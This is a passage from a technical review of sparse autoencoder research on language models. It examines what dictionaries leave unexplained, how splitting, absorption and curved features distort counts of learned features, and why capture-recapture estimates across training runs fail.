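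Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the observed features without interference. This is difficult to reconcile with the linear view, in which every independent feature needs its own dimension to avoid interference, however rarely it is active. They mention that a network might use 1,000 interpretable features but have an effective count of only 50. If such a network had 100 dimensions, their ratio of effective features to dimensions would be 0.5, indicating no superposition, even though the network was storing ten times as many features as it had dimensions. They recommend using the measure to compare networks under the same settings, not to count features literally.

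## What is in the activations that dictionaries fail to explain?

Researchers in this field first used "dark matter" for features too rare for a dictionary to find, like most of those in the frequency extrapolation. Chris Olah seems to have introduced the term in July 2024, in Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2024). The widest Sonnet dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times more features, each correspondingly rarer. He also thought that models might have many extremely rare features for memorised text. Features like these could be the vast majority, and extracting them might be impossible without much more efficient methods.

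Later that year, Engels and colleagues used the same term for the variance in the activations that a dictionary leaves unexplained. On their fitted curve for Gemma 2 9B, a dictionary with a million latents misses about 22% of the variance. Even if the layer had a billion features, those beyond the first million would account for only about 3% of the variance, so missing features would not explain the other 19%.

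### Could it be noise?

Gao and colleagues were initially unsure why their error curves should level off above zero. They suggested that activations might contain structure other than sparse features or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. As a control, they trained dictionaries on random Gaussian vectors. According to Shi and colleagues, the error on these vectors fell roughly as n^(−0.04), where n is the dictionary's width, compared with n^(−0.26) on activations from GPT-2 small. Doubling the width therefore removed about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real activations.

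A rough calculation shows why noise is so hard to compress this way. Gaussian noise has no preferred directions, so a dictionary can only spread its latents over the whole space. Among n random directions in d dimensions, the one closest to a given vector accounts for about 2 ln(n)/d of the vector's squared length. If k latents each remove that share of what remains, the error is about

exp(−2k ln(n)/d) = n^(−2k/d).

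With 768 dimensions and 32 active latents, the exponent is −0.08, which is small, like the measured one. With the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B and 60 active latents, it is −0.03.

A mixture of sparse features and noise would therefore give an error curve that falls and then appears to level off. The control shows that noise could produce the fitted constant. It doesn't show that the activations contain noise, since other structure that a sparse dictionary can't exploit would have the same effect.

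It is also unclear what noise would mean here, since a language model normally computes its activations from the text without randomness. The noise could be the sum of many weak features that are active together, because a sum of many small independent values looks Gaussian. But if 5,000 such features were active on every token, there would be more unknown values than the layer has dimensions. In general no decoder could recover them, so they wouldn't count as features in superposition.

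### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues looked for structure in the errors of 329 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each and discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage, because dictionaries reconstruct early tokens unusually well. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

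The main regression predicts the error vector as a linear function of the activation. Suppose an activation is the sum of two features at right angles, and the dictionary has a latent for only the first. The error is then the second feature's contribution, and projecting the activation onto that feature's direction recovers it exactly. If the dictionary has both latents but the second fails to activate when its feature is weak, the error depends on a threshold, and no linear map can fully predict it. Linearly predictable error therefore suggests that the dictionary is missing features, while other error suggests that it inaccurately represents some features it has.

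On the held-out activations, R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across dictionaries. It was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents. (These figures are averages over the coordinates of the error vector. Shi and colleagues caution that such an average isn't necessarily the share of the error's total variance.)

Shrinkage can explain at most a minor part of the result. The reconstructions from Google's dictionaries were about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the regression only corrected for this, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine near 1. The actual cosine was around 0.5, so only about a quarter of the predicted error's squared length lay along the activation.

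Another regression predicted the squared length of the error, a single number per token. Its R² was much higher, between 0.70 and 0.95. Missing features would also produce a high R². Suppose the missing features are at right angles, and feature i is either off or active at strength sᵢ. The squared length of the error is then the sum of sᵢ² over the active features. A probe that is the sum of all the missing features' directions, each multiplied by its sᵢ, gives exactly this value. If strengths vary or directions overlap, the prediction is only approximate.

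Wider dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a smaller dictionary's squared error on each token by a constant predicted a larger dictionary's error well. Widening the dictionary seems to reduce the error a little on most of the difficult tokens instead of eliminating it on some of them.

### Three parts of the error

Engels and colleagues used the first regression to divide the error into three parts:

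- **Absent features** are the part that shrinks as the dictionary gets wider.
- **Remaining linear error** is what the regression would still predict for an extremely wide dictionary.
- **Nonlinear error** is what remains after adding the regression's prediction to the dictionary's reconstruction.

The split relies on nonlinear error staying roughly constant as the dictionary gets wider. This held in two middle layers, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, provided L0 was about the same. Engels and colleagues assumed that it would hold at larger widths too. The fitted curve for total error levels off above that constant, so some linear error should remain however wide the dictionary gets.

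In their figures for the dictionary with 16,384 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal. The fitted curve gives that dictionary's total error as 0.311, so each error would be about 0.155.

| Latents | Total FVU | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.155 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 0.155 |
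| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.155 |

By this estimate, about 70% of the error at a million latents is nonlinear, and only about 15% comes from absent features.

The evidence that nonlinear error stays constant is weaker in four other layers, where the error fell somewhat as dictionaries widened, although there were too few dictionaries to be sure. Nonlinear error also fell when more latents were active. Its size therefore depends partly on how sparse the trainer makes the dictionary, so it isn't a fixed amount of unexplainable material in the activations.

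### Do the parts really differ?

Engels and colleagues tested whether the split was more than a by-product of the regression. They trained one new sparse autoencoder on the linear part of the 16,384-latent dictionary's errors and another on the nonlinear part. The first left 54% of the variance unexplained and the second left 59%. They also had a language model write explanations for 1,000 latents from each autoencoder and use them to predict when the latents would activate. Its predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for the latents trained on the linear part.

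Both differences are in the expected direction, but small. Neither autoencoder's score establishes that its part contains features, because a dictionary can explain some of the variance even in pure noise. By the rough formula above, a dictionary with 16,384 latents, 60 of them active, would explain about 28% of the variance in 3,584-dimensional noise.

The squared length of the nonlinear error was also noticeably harder to predict from the activation than that of the linear error. The squared length of the complete activation was almost perfectly predictable. This fits the idea that activations are mostly sums of separate features, while nonlinear error is not mostly such a sum.

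But nonlinear error does affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers ran Gemma on the dictionary's reconstruction and added back one part of the error, loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Restoring nonlinear error would have made no difference if later layers did not use it.

They also tried to reduce the nonlinear error. The slower search for latent values, which had lowered the total error, barely changed the nonlinear part. They suspect that the search corrects only easy mistakes such as shrinkage. Dictionaries for the components that feed into the layer helped somewhat more. Their reconstructions predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so some of what one layer's dictionary gets wrong can be recovered from dictionaries earlier in the model.

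### The dense component and its assumptions

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues added a term to the linear picture:

x = Σ zᵢaᵢ + Dense(x).

Dense(x) stands for anything that isn't confined to a low-dimensional linear subspace, such as Gaussian noise or features that the model represents nonlinearly. A sparse dictionary can't learn it. The error has three sources: the dense component, features for which the dictionary has no latent, and the dictionary's mistakes in reconstructing the features it has learned.

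The method for separating these sources assumes that no linear map can predict the introduced error from the activation. If a map can predict some of it, the method underestimates the introduced error and overestimates the dense component. Shrinkage is an introduced error that a linear map can partly predict, so the assumption doesn't hold exactly.

The method also requires the missing features and the dense component to be at right angles to the learned features, because a linear map cannot fully separate them otherwise. But features in superposition overlap, and a simple calculation shows how much that overlap could distort the split.

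1. Suppose that an activation consists only of independent features whose directions are spread evenly over the space. There is no dense component, and the dictionary reconstructs every feature it has learned perfectly.
2. The dictionary lacks features that account for a share φ of the variance. The FVU is then φ, and the error consists entirely of missing features.
3. In any direction, missing features contribute a share φ of the variance and learned features contribute the rest. The best linear prediction of the error is therefore φ times the activation.
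4. This prediction has an R² of only φ. It leaves behind a share φ(1 − φ) of the activation's variance, which the method classifies as nonlinear error.

With an FVU of 0.2, the method would classify 80% of the error as nonlinear, even though all of it came from ordinary missing features.

In a similar experiment, Engels and colleagues built synthetic activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and removed some of the directions to imitate a dictionary's reconstruction. They added no noise, so the estimated nonlinear error should have been zero. Instead, as they removed more directions, it rose and then fell in a parabola, the same shape as the formula φ(1 − φ).

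They attributed the failure to random directions being a poor imitation of real activations, and a more realistic test supports this explanation. They used a real dictionary's reconstructions as the synthetic activations, so that they knew every feature, and passed these through the dictionary again with some latents removed. They added noise to the activations to imitate the dense component, and to the reconstructions to imitate introduced error. The method's estimates of the dense component and the introduced error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added.

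The simple calculation predicts an R² of 0.31 for the 16,384-latent dictionary, but the value for real activations is about 0.5, so the missing part must be more concentrated in directions of its own than randomly spread features would be. The calculation also predicts that nonlinear error should fall from 0.21 to 0.17 between 16,384 and a million latents, but the measured error stayed roughly constant. Missing features in random directions can't explain the whole error, but they could still make up some of the part labelled nonlinear.

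*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries trained only on clinical text. The clinical dictionaries' errors were smaller, harder to predict linearly, and more purely nonlinear. The paper concludes that Google's dictionaries leave out linear features that a specialised dictionary can learn. The smaller errors are good evidence for this. The drop in linear predictability adds less, because R² falls whenever the error does in the simple calculation above.

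### Features that are active much of the time

Sparse autoencoders are also badly suited to features that are active on a large share of tokens, because they are trained to use only a few latents per token. Dictionaries still contain some latents that are active this often, called dense latents, and researchers have disagreed about whether they are artefacts of training.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents, which they defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens, are an artifact of training. They removed the subspace spanned by a dictionary's dense latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new dictionary on what remained. The new dictionary had hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before.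 Since the training procedure was the same, the dense latents must reflect something in the activations.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative along one line. Counting latents would count each such quantity twice.

Sun and colleagues identified what some dense latents do. Some track the token's position in a sentence, paragraph or passage. Others affect how uncertain the model's prediction is, or promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. The researchers explained less than half of all dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

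One group is particularly awkward for anyone counting features. In a text about a casino, one pair of latents seemed to distinguish facts about the casino from the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair seemed to distinguish healthcare from a press conference. The researchers pushed the model's activations along such pairs and asked another language model which of the two concepts the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when its examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. If these directions really do take their meaning from the context, one direction can represent many properties, and a count of directions would be lower than a count of properties. (The directions might also have some general meaning that nobody has recognised.)

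In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues added a small linear channel for dense structure alongside a sparse autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Engels and colleagues had suggested this kind of design. The channel could carry 24 dimensions of the activation without any sparsity limit, and it reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Removing the 24-dimensional component from the model multiplied its next-token loss by 7.5, so the model depends on it heavily.

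This component can't be all of Dense(x), which by definition doesn't fit into a low-dimensional subspace. It also adds little to a feature count. Features active on most tokens can't usefully share dimensions, so 24 dimensions can hold roughly 24 of them.

### Variance and behaviour

Deng and colleagues also removed the 24 directions with the most variance. These directions span almost the same subspace as their component, but removing them multiplied the loss by only 2.8. The variance in a part of the activation is therefore a poor guide to how much the model uses that part.

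Shi and colleagues cite a contrasting example from a 2024 study by Braun and colleagues. At one site in a model, the direction with the most variance had no effect on behaviour after the first token. An ordinary dictionary still used 593 latents to represent it, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two.

Measures of how well a dictionary preserves a model's behaviour also disagree. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstructions worsens its performance by the equivalent of losing 90% of its training compute, yet the same dictionary scores 98.2% on another common measure. That measure compares the damage with the damage from setting the layer's output to zero, which is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

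Circuit tracing gives another measure. Researchers replace a model's feed-forward layers with transcoder latents and follow how these affect one another and the final prediction. The latents don't reproduce the layers exactly, so the researchers add an error node for each layer and token to supply the difference. The replacement then gives the same output as the original model on the prompt being studied. The share of influence that passes through error nodes indicates how much the latents leave unexplained.

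Shi and colleagues report figures from Anthropic's 2025 work on an 18-layer model. With a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million latents, 61% of the influence from the input to the output, weighted by strength, travelled along paths without an error node. With single-layer transcoders of the same total size, the share was 37%.

Most of that improvement probably comes from shorter paths. The average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the single-layer ones, and a longer path has more chances to pass through an error node. If every step is equally likely to avoid an error node, the two scores correspond to about 81% and 76% per step. A separate score for individual connections improved only from 0.78 to 0.80. The 39% therefore depends partly on how many steps the explanation has.

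Circuits also depend on error nodes. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Marks and colleagues in which removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the circuits the researchers had found. Removing the error nodes for attention and feed-forward layers disrupted them less.

### A small component with a large effect

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a more striking example of the gap between variance and behaviour. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction, called a J-lens vector, that on average across many contexts makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

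They then asked how much of a concept's representation these vectors capture in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

1. They prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and recorded the activation just before its response. Subtracting the average for 100 other concepts gave a vector for that concept.
2. They approximated this vector with a combination of 16 J-lens vectors. The approximation accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance.
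3. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they exchanged the component for its chosen item with the component for another item.

Swapping the small component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the larger component, which makes up the other 93% or so, and 88% for the J-lens vectors for the two words. When the researchers also stopped the larger component from changing the J-lens directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

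The experiment tested whether the model could name a concept, and J-lens vectors are by construction the directions that lead to words, so the other 93% of the representation may still be useful. The researchers also scaled all the changes to the same size. A component with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the full vector's length, so they enlarged it about fourfold. The result shows that the component has a large effect for its size, but doesn't show that it has most of the effect at its natural strength.

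Dictionaries also capture structure in the remaining 93%. Most sparse autoencoder latents lie outside the J-lens component, and many of them represent grammar and other routine properties of text.

### Why the percentages don't combine

Each of these percentages is a share of something different.

| Share | Part in question | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Error of a million-latent dictionary, Gemma 2 9B | Variance of the activations at one layer |
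| 1.8% | Extra loss from GPT-4's 16-million-latent dictionary | Extra loss from setting the layer's output to zero |
| 90% | Training compute effectively lost with the same dictionary | Compute used to pretrain GPT-4 |
| 39% | Paths that meet an error node | Strength-weighted influence from input to output |
| 93% | Part outside 16 J-lens vectors | Variance of a concept vector |

The second and third rows describe the same substitution in the same model. No general formula converts one row into another, because the relation depends on which directions the later layers use. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, one with 80% of the variance that later layers don't use, and one with 20% that determines the output. A dictionary that captures only the first has an FVU of 0.2 but destroys the model's behaviour, while one that captures only the second has an FVU of 0.8 but preserves the behaviour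 perfectly.

None of these percentages is a share of features, so a 39% error share doesn't mean that 39% of the features are missing. How many features the residual could add depends on what it consists of.

Features missing from the dictionaries could add by far the most to the count, although they are a small part of the error. If a billion features share 3% of the variance, each accounts for three parts in 100 billion on average. A feature that occurs once in 10 billion tokens would probably not occur in the 247,000 activations that Engels and colleagues used. Measuring the total error more accurately on a sample like that wouldn't reveal how many such features there are.

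The remaining linear error could add far fewer features to the count if it comes from dense features, because a layer can't store many more dense features than it has dimensions (3,584 in Gemma 2 9B). The number could be higher if some of this error comes from sparse features that the dictionary consistently fails to learn.

Nonlinear error is the largest part of what dictionaries fail to explain, and the hardest to interpret. Missing features whose directions overlap with learned ones add to M, but mistakes in reconstructing features that already have latents don't, however much variance they involve. The regression can't reliably separate the two. Features that lie along curves could also produce nonlinear error.

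## Does the count measure the model or the dictionary?

The number of live latents would equal the number of features if training gave every feature exactly one latent. The training loss doesn't require this. A dictionary can sometimes lower its loss by using many latents for one feature, which makes the count too high, or one latent for several features, which makes it too low.

### Two clusters, a thousand latents

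Splitting can occur even in data with almost no structure. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, drew points from two round Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, with centres at a distance of 2 on either side of the origin. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre. When they trained a dictionary with only two latents and a suitable sparsity penalty, it learned roughly those two directions.

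They then built an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents, drawing its encoder directions at random from the two clusters and tuning only their overall scale. This dictionary had a lower loss than the best two-latent one at every penalty they compared, up to the point where the two latents hardly ever activated. The comparison used the expected loss on unlimited data, so more data would not reverse the result. Wide dictionaries that they trained also ended up with many active latents.

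This happens because most of the variance is scatter within the clusters. Each cluster has a variance of 1 in each of the 100 dimensions, and the separation of the centres adds 4, for a total of 104. Two latents on the line through the centres can account only for the variance along that line, which is 5, or less than 5% of the total. A set of 1,000 latents can also reconstruct some of the remaining scatter, so the extra latents respond to something in the data, but not to more clusters. This example proves that splitting can happen however much data there is, but it is weak evidence of how common splitting is in language models, whose activations are much less noisy.

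### Combinations of features

Splitting can also produce latents for combinations of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe it, but a wider dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates one latent instead of two. The same reduction in active latents favoured a separate latent for New York City. The overcount grows quickly as colours and shapes are added. Ten of each are 20 features but make 100 combinations.

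To find out whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues took a dictionary of 49,152 latents for GPT-2 small and trained a second sparse autoencoder on the latents' directions. The second autoencoder had 2,304 units, used about four of them for each latent, and explained 55% of the variance of the directions. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. When they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's units and asked it to pick the right latent out of five, it succeeded 73% of the time.

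This is much more than chance would produce. By the rough noise formula in the previous section, four units out of 2,304 would explain only about 8% of the variance of random directions in 768 dimensions. So the latents share a lot of structure, and 49,152 is probably well above the number of independent parts.

It would be wrong to replace 49,152 with 2,304, though, because the researchers chose that width too. Nearly half of the variance also remains unexplained, and some of it could be specific to each latent. If the model has a direction for Einstein as well as directions for scientists and Germany, a latent that mixes all three would still decompose this way, and the Einstein feature would be in the unexplained part.

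### Features that lie along a curve

In the linear picture, each feature has a single direction, but some properties seem to need more than one. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, also found curved arrangements for colours, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the relevant next tokens changed smoothly, so the model seems to use the position on the curve.

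A dictionary can exactly reconstruct every point on a two-dimensional circle with four latents, two for each axis because latent values can't be negative. Most points then activate two latents. Only one is active per point if the latents are spaced around the circle and each point uses the nearest, but the reconstruction is then approximate. The average error is about 18% of the squared length with four evenly spaced latents, 6% with seven and 1.7% with 14, and each further doubling divides it by about four. One curved feature can therefore occupy as many latents as the trainer provides, because each added latent reduces the error.

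*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) supports this with a theorem about features whose values fill a sphere. It proves that a dictionary with one latent for each axis, and spare latents that duplicate these, is not a local minimum of the usual loss. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving the duplicates to new directions.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of dictionary on one layer of Llama. For each curved structure, they selected the latents that best explained it, one at a time. The share explained kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the structure occupies. Among the latents for years, some activated every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others tracked the decade. Latents for the same structure didn't reliably point in similar directions, so comparing directions, as Bussmann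 and Leask did to find new latents, would not remove this kind of overcount.

### How one feature could absorb most of the latents

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how curved features could affect the count in a very wide dictionary. It treats training as a decision about how many latents to give each feature.

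1. Rank the features by how often they occur, and suppose that the i-th occurs with a probability pᵢ proportional to i^(−1−α). Assume that features lie at right angles and don't share latents. The total loss is then the sum of pᵢL(nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of latents for feature i and L is the loss on that feature when it occurs.
2. If a feature is a single direction, one latent reconstructs it and a second adds nothing. When all features are like this, the result is the same as in the earlier model of the error curve: N latents find the N most common features, and the loss falls as N^(−α).
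3. If a feature is curved, more latents keep helping. Suppose that L(n) = n^(−β), where a small β means that the loss falls slowly.
4. In the best dictionary, moving a latent from one feature to another can't reduce the loss. The benefit of the last latent, which is about pᵢβnᵢ^(−1−β), must therefore be the same for every feature. It follows that nᵢ is proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)), so common features get more latents.
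5. If β is larger than α, the number of features found still grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the most common features take an ever larger share of the latents. The number of features found then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), while the loss falls as N^(−β).

In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature curved and gave it a β far below α. A dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. Nearly all of the other 97 million latents were used for the curved feature.

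The balance in step 4 gives almost the same result if β is 0.05, and it also gives the figures for narrower dictionaries. The loss below is in units of the curved feature's loss with one latent.

| Latents | On the curved feature | Other features found | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 0.58 |
| 1 million | 890,000 | 108,000 | 0.51 |
| 10 million | 9.4 million | 560,000 | 0.45 |
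| 100 million | 97 million | 2.9 million | 0.40 |

Each tenfold increase in width reduces the loss by about 12%, which looks like an ordinary power law. You cannot tell from the last column alone that 97% of the latents were used for one feature. The exponent that Engels and colleagues fitted for Gemma 2 9B, 0.317, could likewise be either α or β.

Whether real dictionaries behave like this depends on the two exponents, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. To estimate α, they ranked the latents of two Google dictionaries by how often they activate, and found that frequency falls with rank, with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57. They interpret this as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by the formula in step 1, a slope of −0.74 means 1 + α is 0.74, so α is −0.26. Zipf's law would make α zero. Any positive β is larger than both −0.26 and zero, so the number of features found would keep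 up with the width. This conclusion assumes that latents stand for features, and α would be higher if rare features were also weaker.

To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial spheres. When all points on a sphere had the same length, the loss kept falling as latents were added, up to at least 10,000, and β was about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. When the lengths also varied, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. Features in language models vary in strength, which Michaud and colleagues call probably the strongest argument against the extreme case. They also found that few latents in Google's dictionaries had very close neighbours, although a crowded surface should produce many.

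The extreme case therefore looks unlikely, but a milder overcount still seems plausible. At two latents per dimension, a feature that occupies eight dimensions would appear in the count 16 times.

### Features that share a latent or lose it

Some features occur only together with a broader one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions an example from earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, in which the broad feature (the parent) is "starts with the letter L" and the narrow one (the child) is the token "lion". Suppose the two features' directions are at right angles and both features have strength 1 when active.

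A dictionary with one latent per feature uses two latents for "lion", one for "starts with L" and one specific to "lion". If the second latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it reconstructs "lion" by itself, which lowers the sparsity penalty by 29%, as it did for New York City. The first latent still handles all other words that begin with L. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the arrangement with the lower penalty. The "starts with L" latent then doesn't activate on "lion", an effect called absorption.

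There are still two latents for two features here, but small changes to the example make the count wrong:

- Suppose that a model has one feature for "day of the week" and another for each of the seven days. Seven latents, each combining the parent with one day, cover every case. The parent's latent has nothing left to do and may die, so the count is seven instead of eight.
- Suppose instead that the child sometimes occurs without its parent. A dictionary with room to spare then does best with three latents, one for each feature alone and one for both together. The count is three instead of two.

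These calculations identify the arrangement with the lowest loss, which training may not reach. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on synthetic data with nested features. None recovered all the features, and none merged features the way theory predicts, even though reconstruction was almost perfect.

Narrow dictionaries can also merge features that often occur together. Suppose "Christmas" and "December" are equally common, and each is present in half of the cases where the other is, but only one latent is available. If the latent represents "Christmas" alone, it misses half of their combined squared length. If it points midway between the two, it misses only a quarter. The narrow dictionary will therefore merge them, making the count one too low. A wider dictionary can separate these two, but width doesn't help with features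 that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably tell such features apart.

Strong features can also keep a dictionary from finding weaker ones, even when it has latents to spare. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They used 216 names and examined one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Using labelled data, they constructed one direction for each name as the recipient and another for each name as the giver. Under a strict standard for matching latents to names, sparse autoencoders often found nearly all the recipients but never more than 22 of the 216 givers, even with 8,192 latents and a wide range of training settings. The giver directions were only slightly weaker. When the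 researchers artificially weakened the recipient directions, the dictionaries found more givers and fewer recipients. The size of the gap depends on how strict the matching standard is, and the gap disappeared under looser standards in a simplified version of the experiment.

### Counting features the way ecologists count fish

If latents reflect the model, two dictionaries that start from different random weights should find the same ones. The degree of overlap might even give an estimate of M, by a method called capture-recapture. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch and mark some, release them, and later catch a second batch. If every fish is equally likely to be caught, the marked share of the second batch equals the marked share of the whole lake. For two dictionaries of width n that share a fraction s of their latents, the same reasoning gives

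M = n/s.

Leask and colleagues report that when they compare GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents have a match, defined as a similarity above 0.7. For two dictionaries of 3,072 latents each, this would imply a total of about 3,270 features. Yet Bussmann and Leask had collected about 40,200 distinct directions from wider dictionaries on the same layer. Applying the same 94% to two dictionaries of 49,152 latents each gives about 52,300 features. With a fixed match rate of 94%, the estimate is always about 6% above the dictionary's width, so it measures the width and not the number of features in the model.

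Dictionaries in other studies agree much less, and the estimates scatter accordingly.

| Model | Width n | Share matched | Implied total n/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, one layer | 3,072 | 94% | 3,270 |
| GPT-2 small, same layer | 49,152 | 94% | 52,300 |
| GPT-2, next layer down | 16,384 | 75% | 21,800 |
| Pythia 160M, feed-forward layer | 32,768 | 42% | 78,000 |
| Llama 3 8B, feed-forward layer | 131,072 | 30% | 437,000 |

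The last two rows come from Paulo and Belrose, who used a stricter test than the others. Each latent had to have its own partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions. For the third row, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 dictionaries that differed only in their starting weights.

The method fails mainly because some features are easier to find than others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia layer. If every latent had a 42% chance of appearing in any other dictionary, only about 1% of the latents in one dictionary would be missing from all eight others. The actual share was about 35%. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same unevenness in GPT-2. Just over half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

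The estimate is too low when dictionaries are more likely to find some features than others. If a layer had 3,000 common features that every dictionary finds and a billion rare ones that none finds, the overlap between dictionaries would be 100% and the estimate would be 3,000.

Other problems make the estimate too high. Unlike a fish, which exists before anyone catches it, a latent may come from just one of many ways to divide the same region of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable latents occupied much the same subspace in every run, even though the individual directions changed. They reproduced the effect with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, confining 20 of the features to a single plane. Every run recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Pooling many runs would count these different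 divisions of one plane as new features.

The match rate also depends on the training method, even though the number of features in a layer can't. On one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and about 60 active, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 10% of latents were unstable under TopK but only 0.3% were under the older ReLU method, which reconstructs activations less accurately.

Longer training also raises the match rate. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), which requires a similarity of 0.9 for a match, the overlap between dictionaries of 16,384 latents rose to about 20% after 200 million activations. However, when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% rather than falling to zero.

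Even perfect agreement between dictionaries wouldn't prove that each latent is a separate feature. If two dictionaries each have four latents spaced evenly around the same circle, every latent is within 45 degrees of one in the other dictionary, wherever on the circle the latents fall. Their similarity is then at least 0.707, so all four would count as matches.

### When the finer structure is real

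Splitting can make the count more accurate, because a narrow dictionary may have one latent for something that the model itself divides further. Leask and colleagues recall an example from Bricken and colleagues involving base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One base64 latent split into three in a wider dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text. The last depends on what the string stands for, so it is hard to dismiss as an arbitrary division.

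Finer latents can also carry information that a narrow dictionary loses. For example, only the wider of two GPT-2 dictionaries had a latent for "make sure". On tokens where that latent was active, the narrower dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, compared with 0.29 higher for the wider dictionary.

The comparison across seeds supports this defence for many latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, so the agreement between seeds on the trained model must come largely from what that model learned. Removing the stable latents also damaged the trained model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which activate less often.

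Unstable latents can also be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose describe one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well in an automated test, but the second dictionary had no similar latent. A single dictionary therefore seems to miss some real structure that another of the same width can capture, as well as whatever a wider one would find.

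None of this shows that each fine latent is a separate feature. A combination like New York City would get a latent in every run because the training objective rewards it each time, and removing that latent would worsen predictions about the city.

### Tests with a known answer

On synthetic data, researchers can compare a dictionary with the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature was active on 0.625% of samples, so about 20 were active at a time. They tested four types of sparse autoencoder, setting the width to 3,200 and the number of active latents to 20 to match the data. A feature counted as recovered if at least one latent had a similarity above 0.8 to it.

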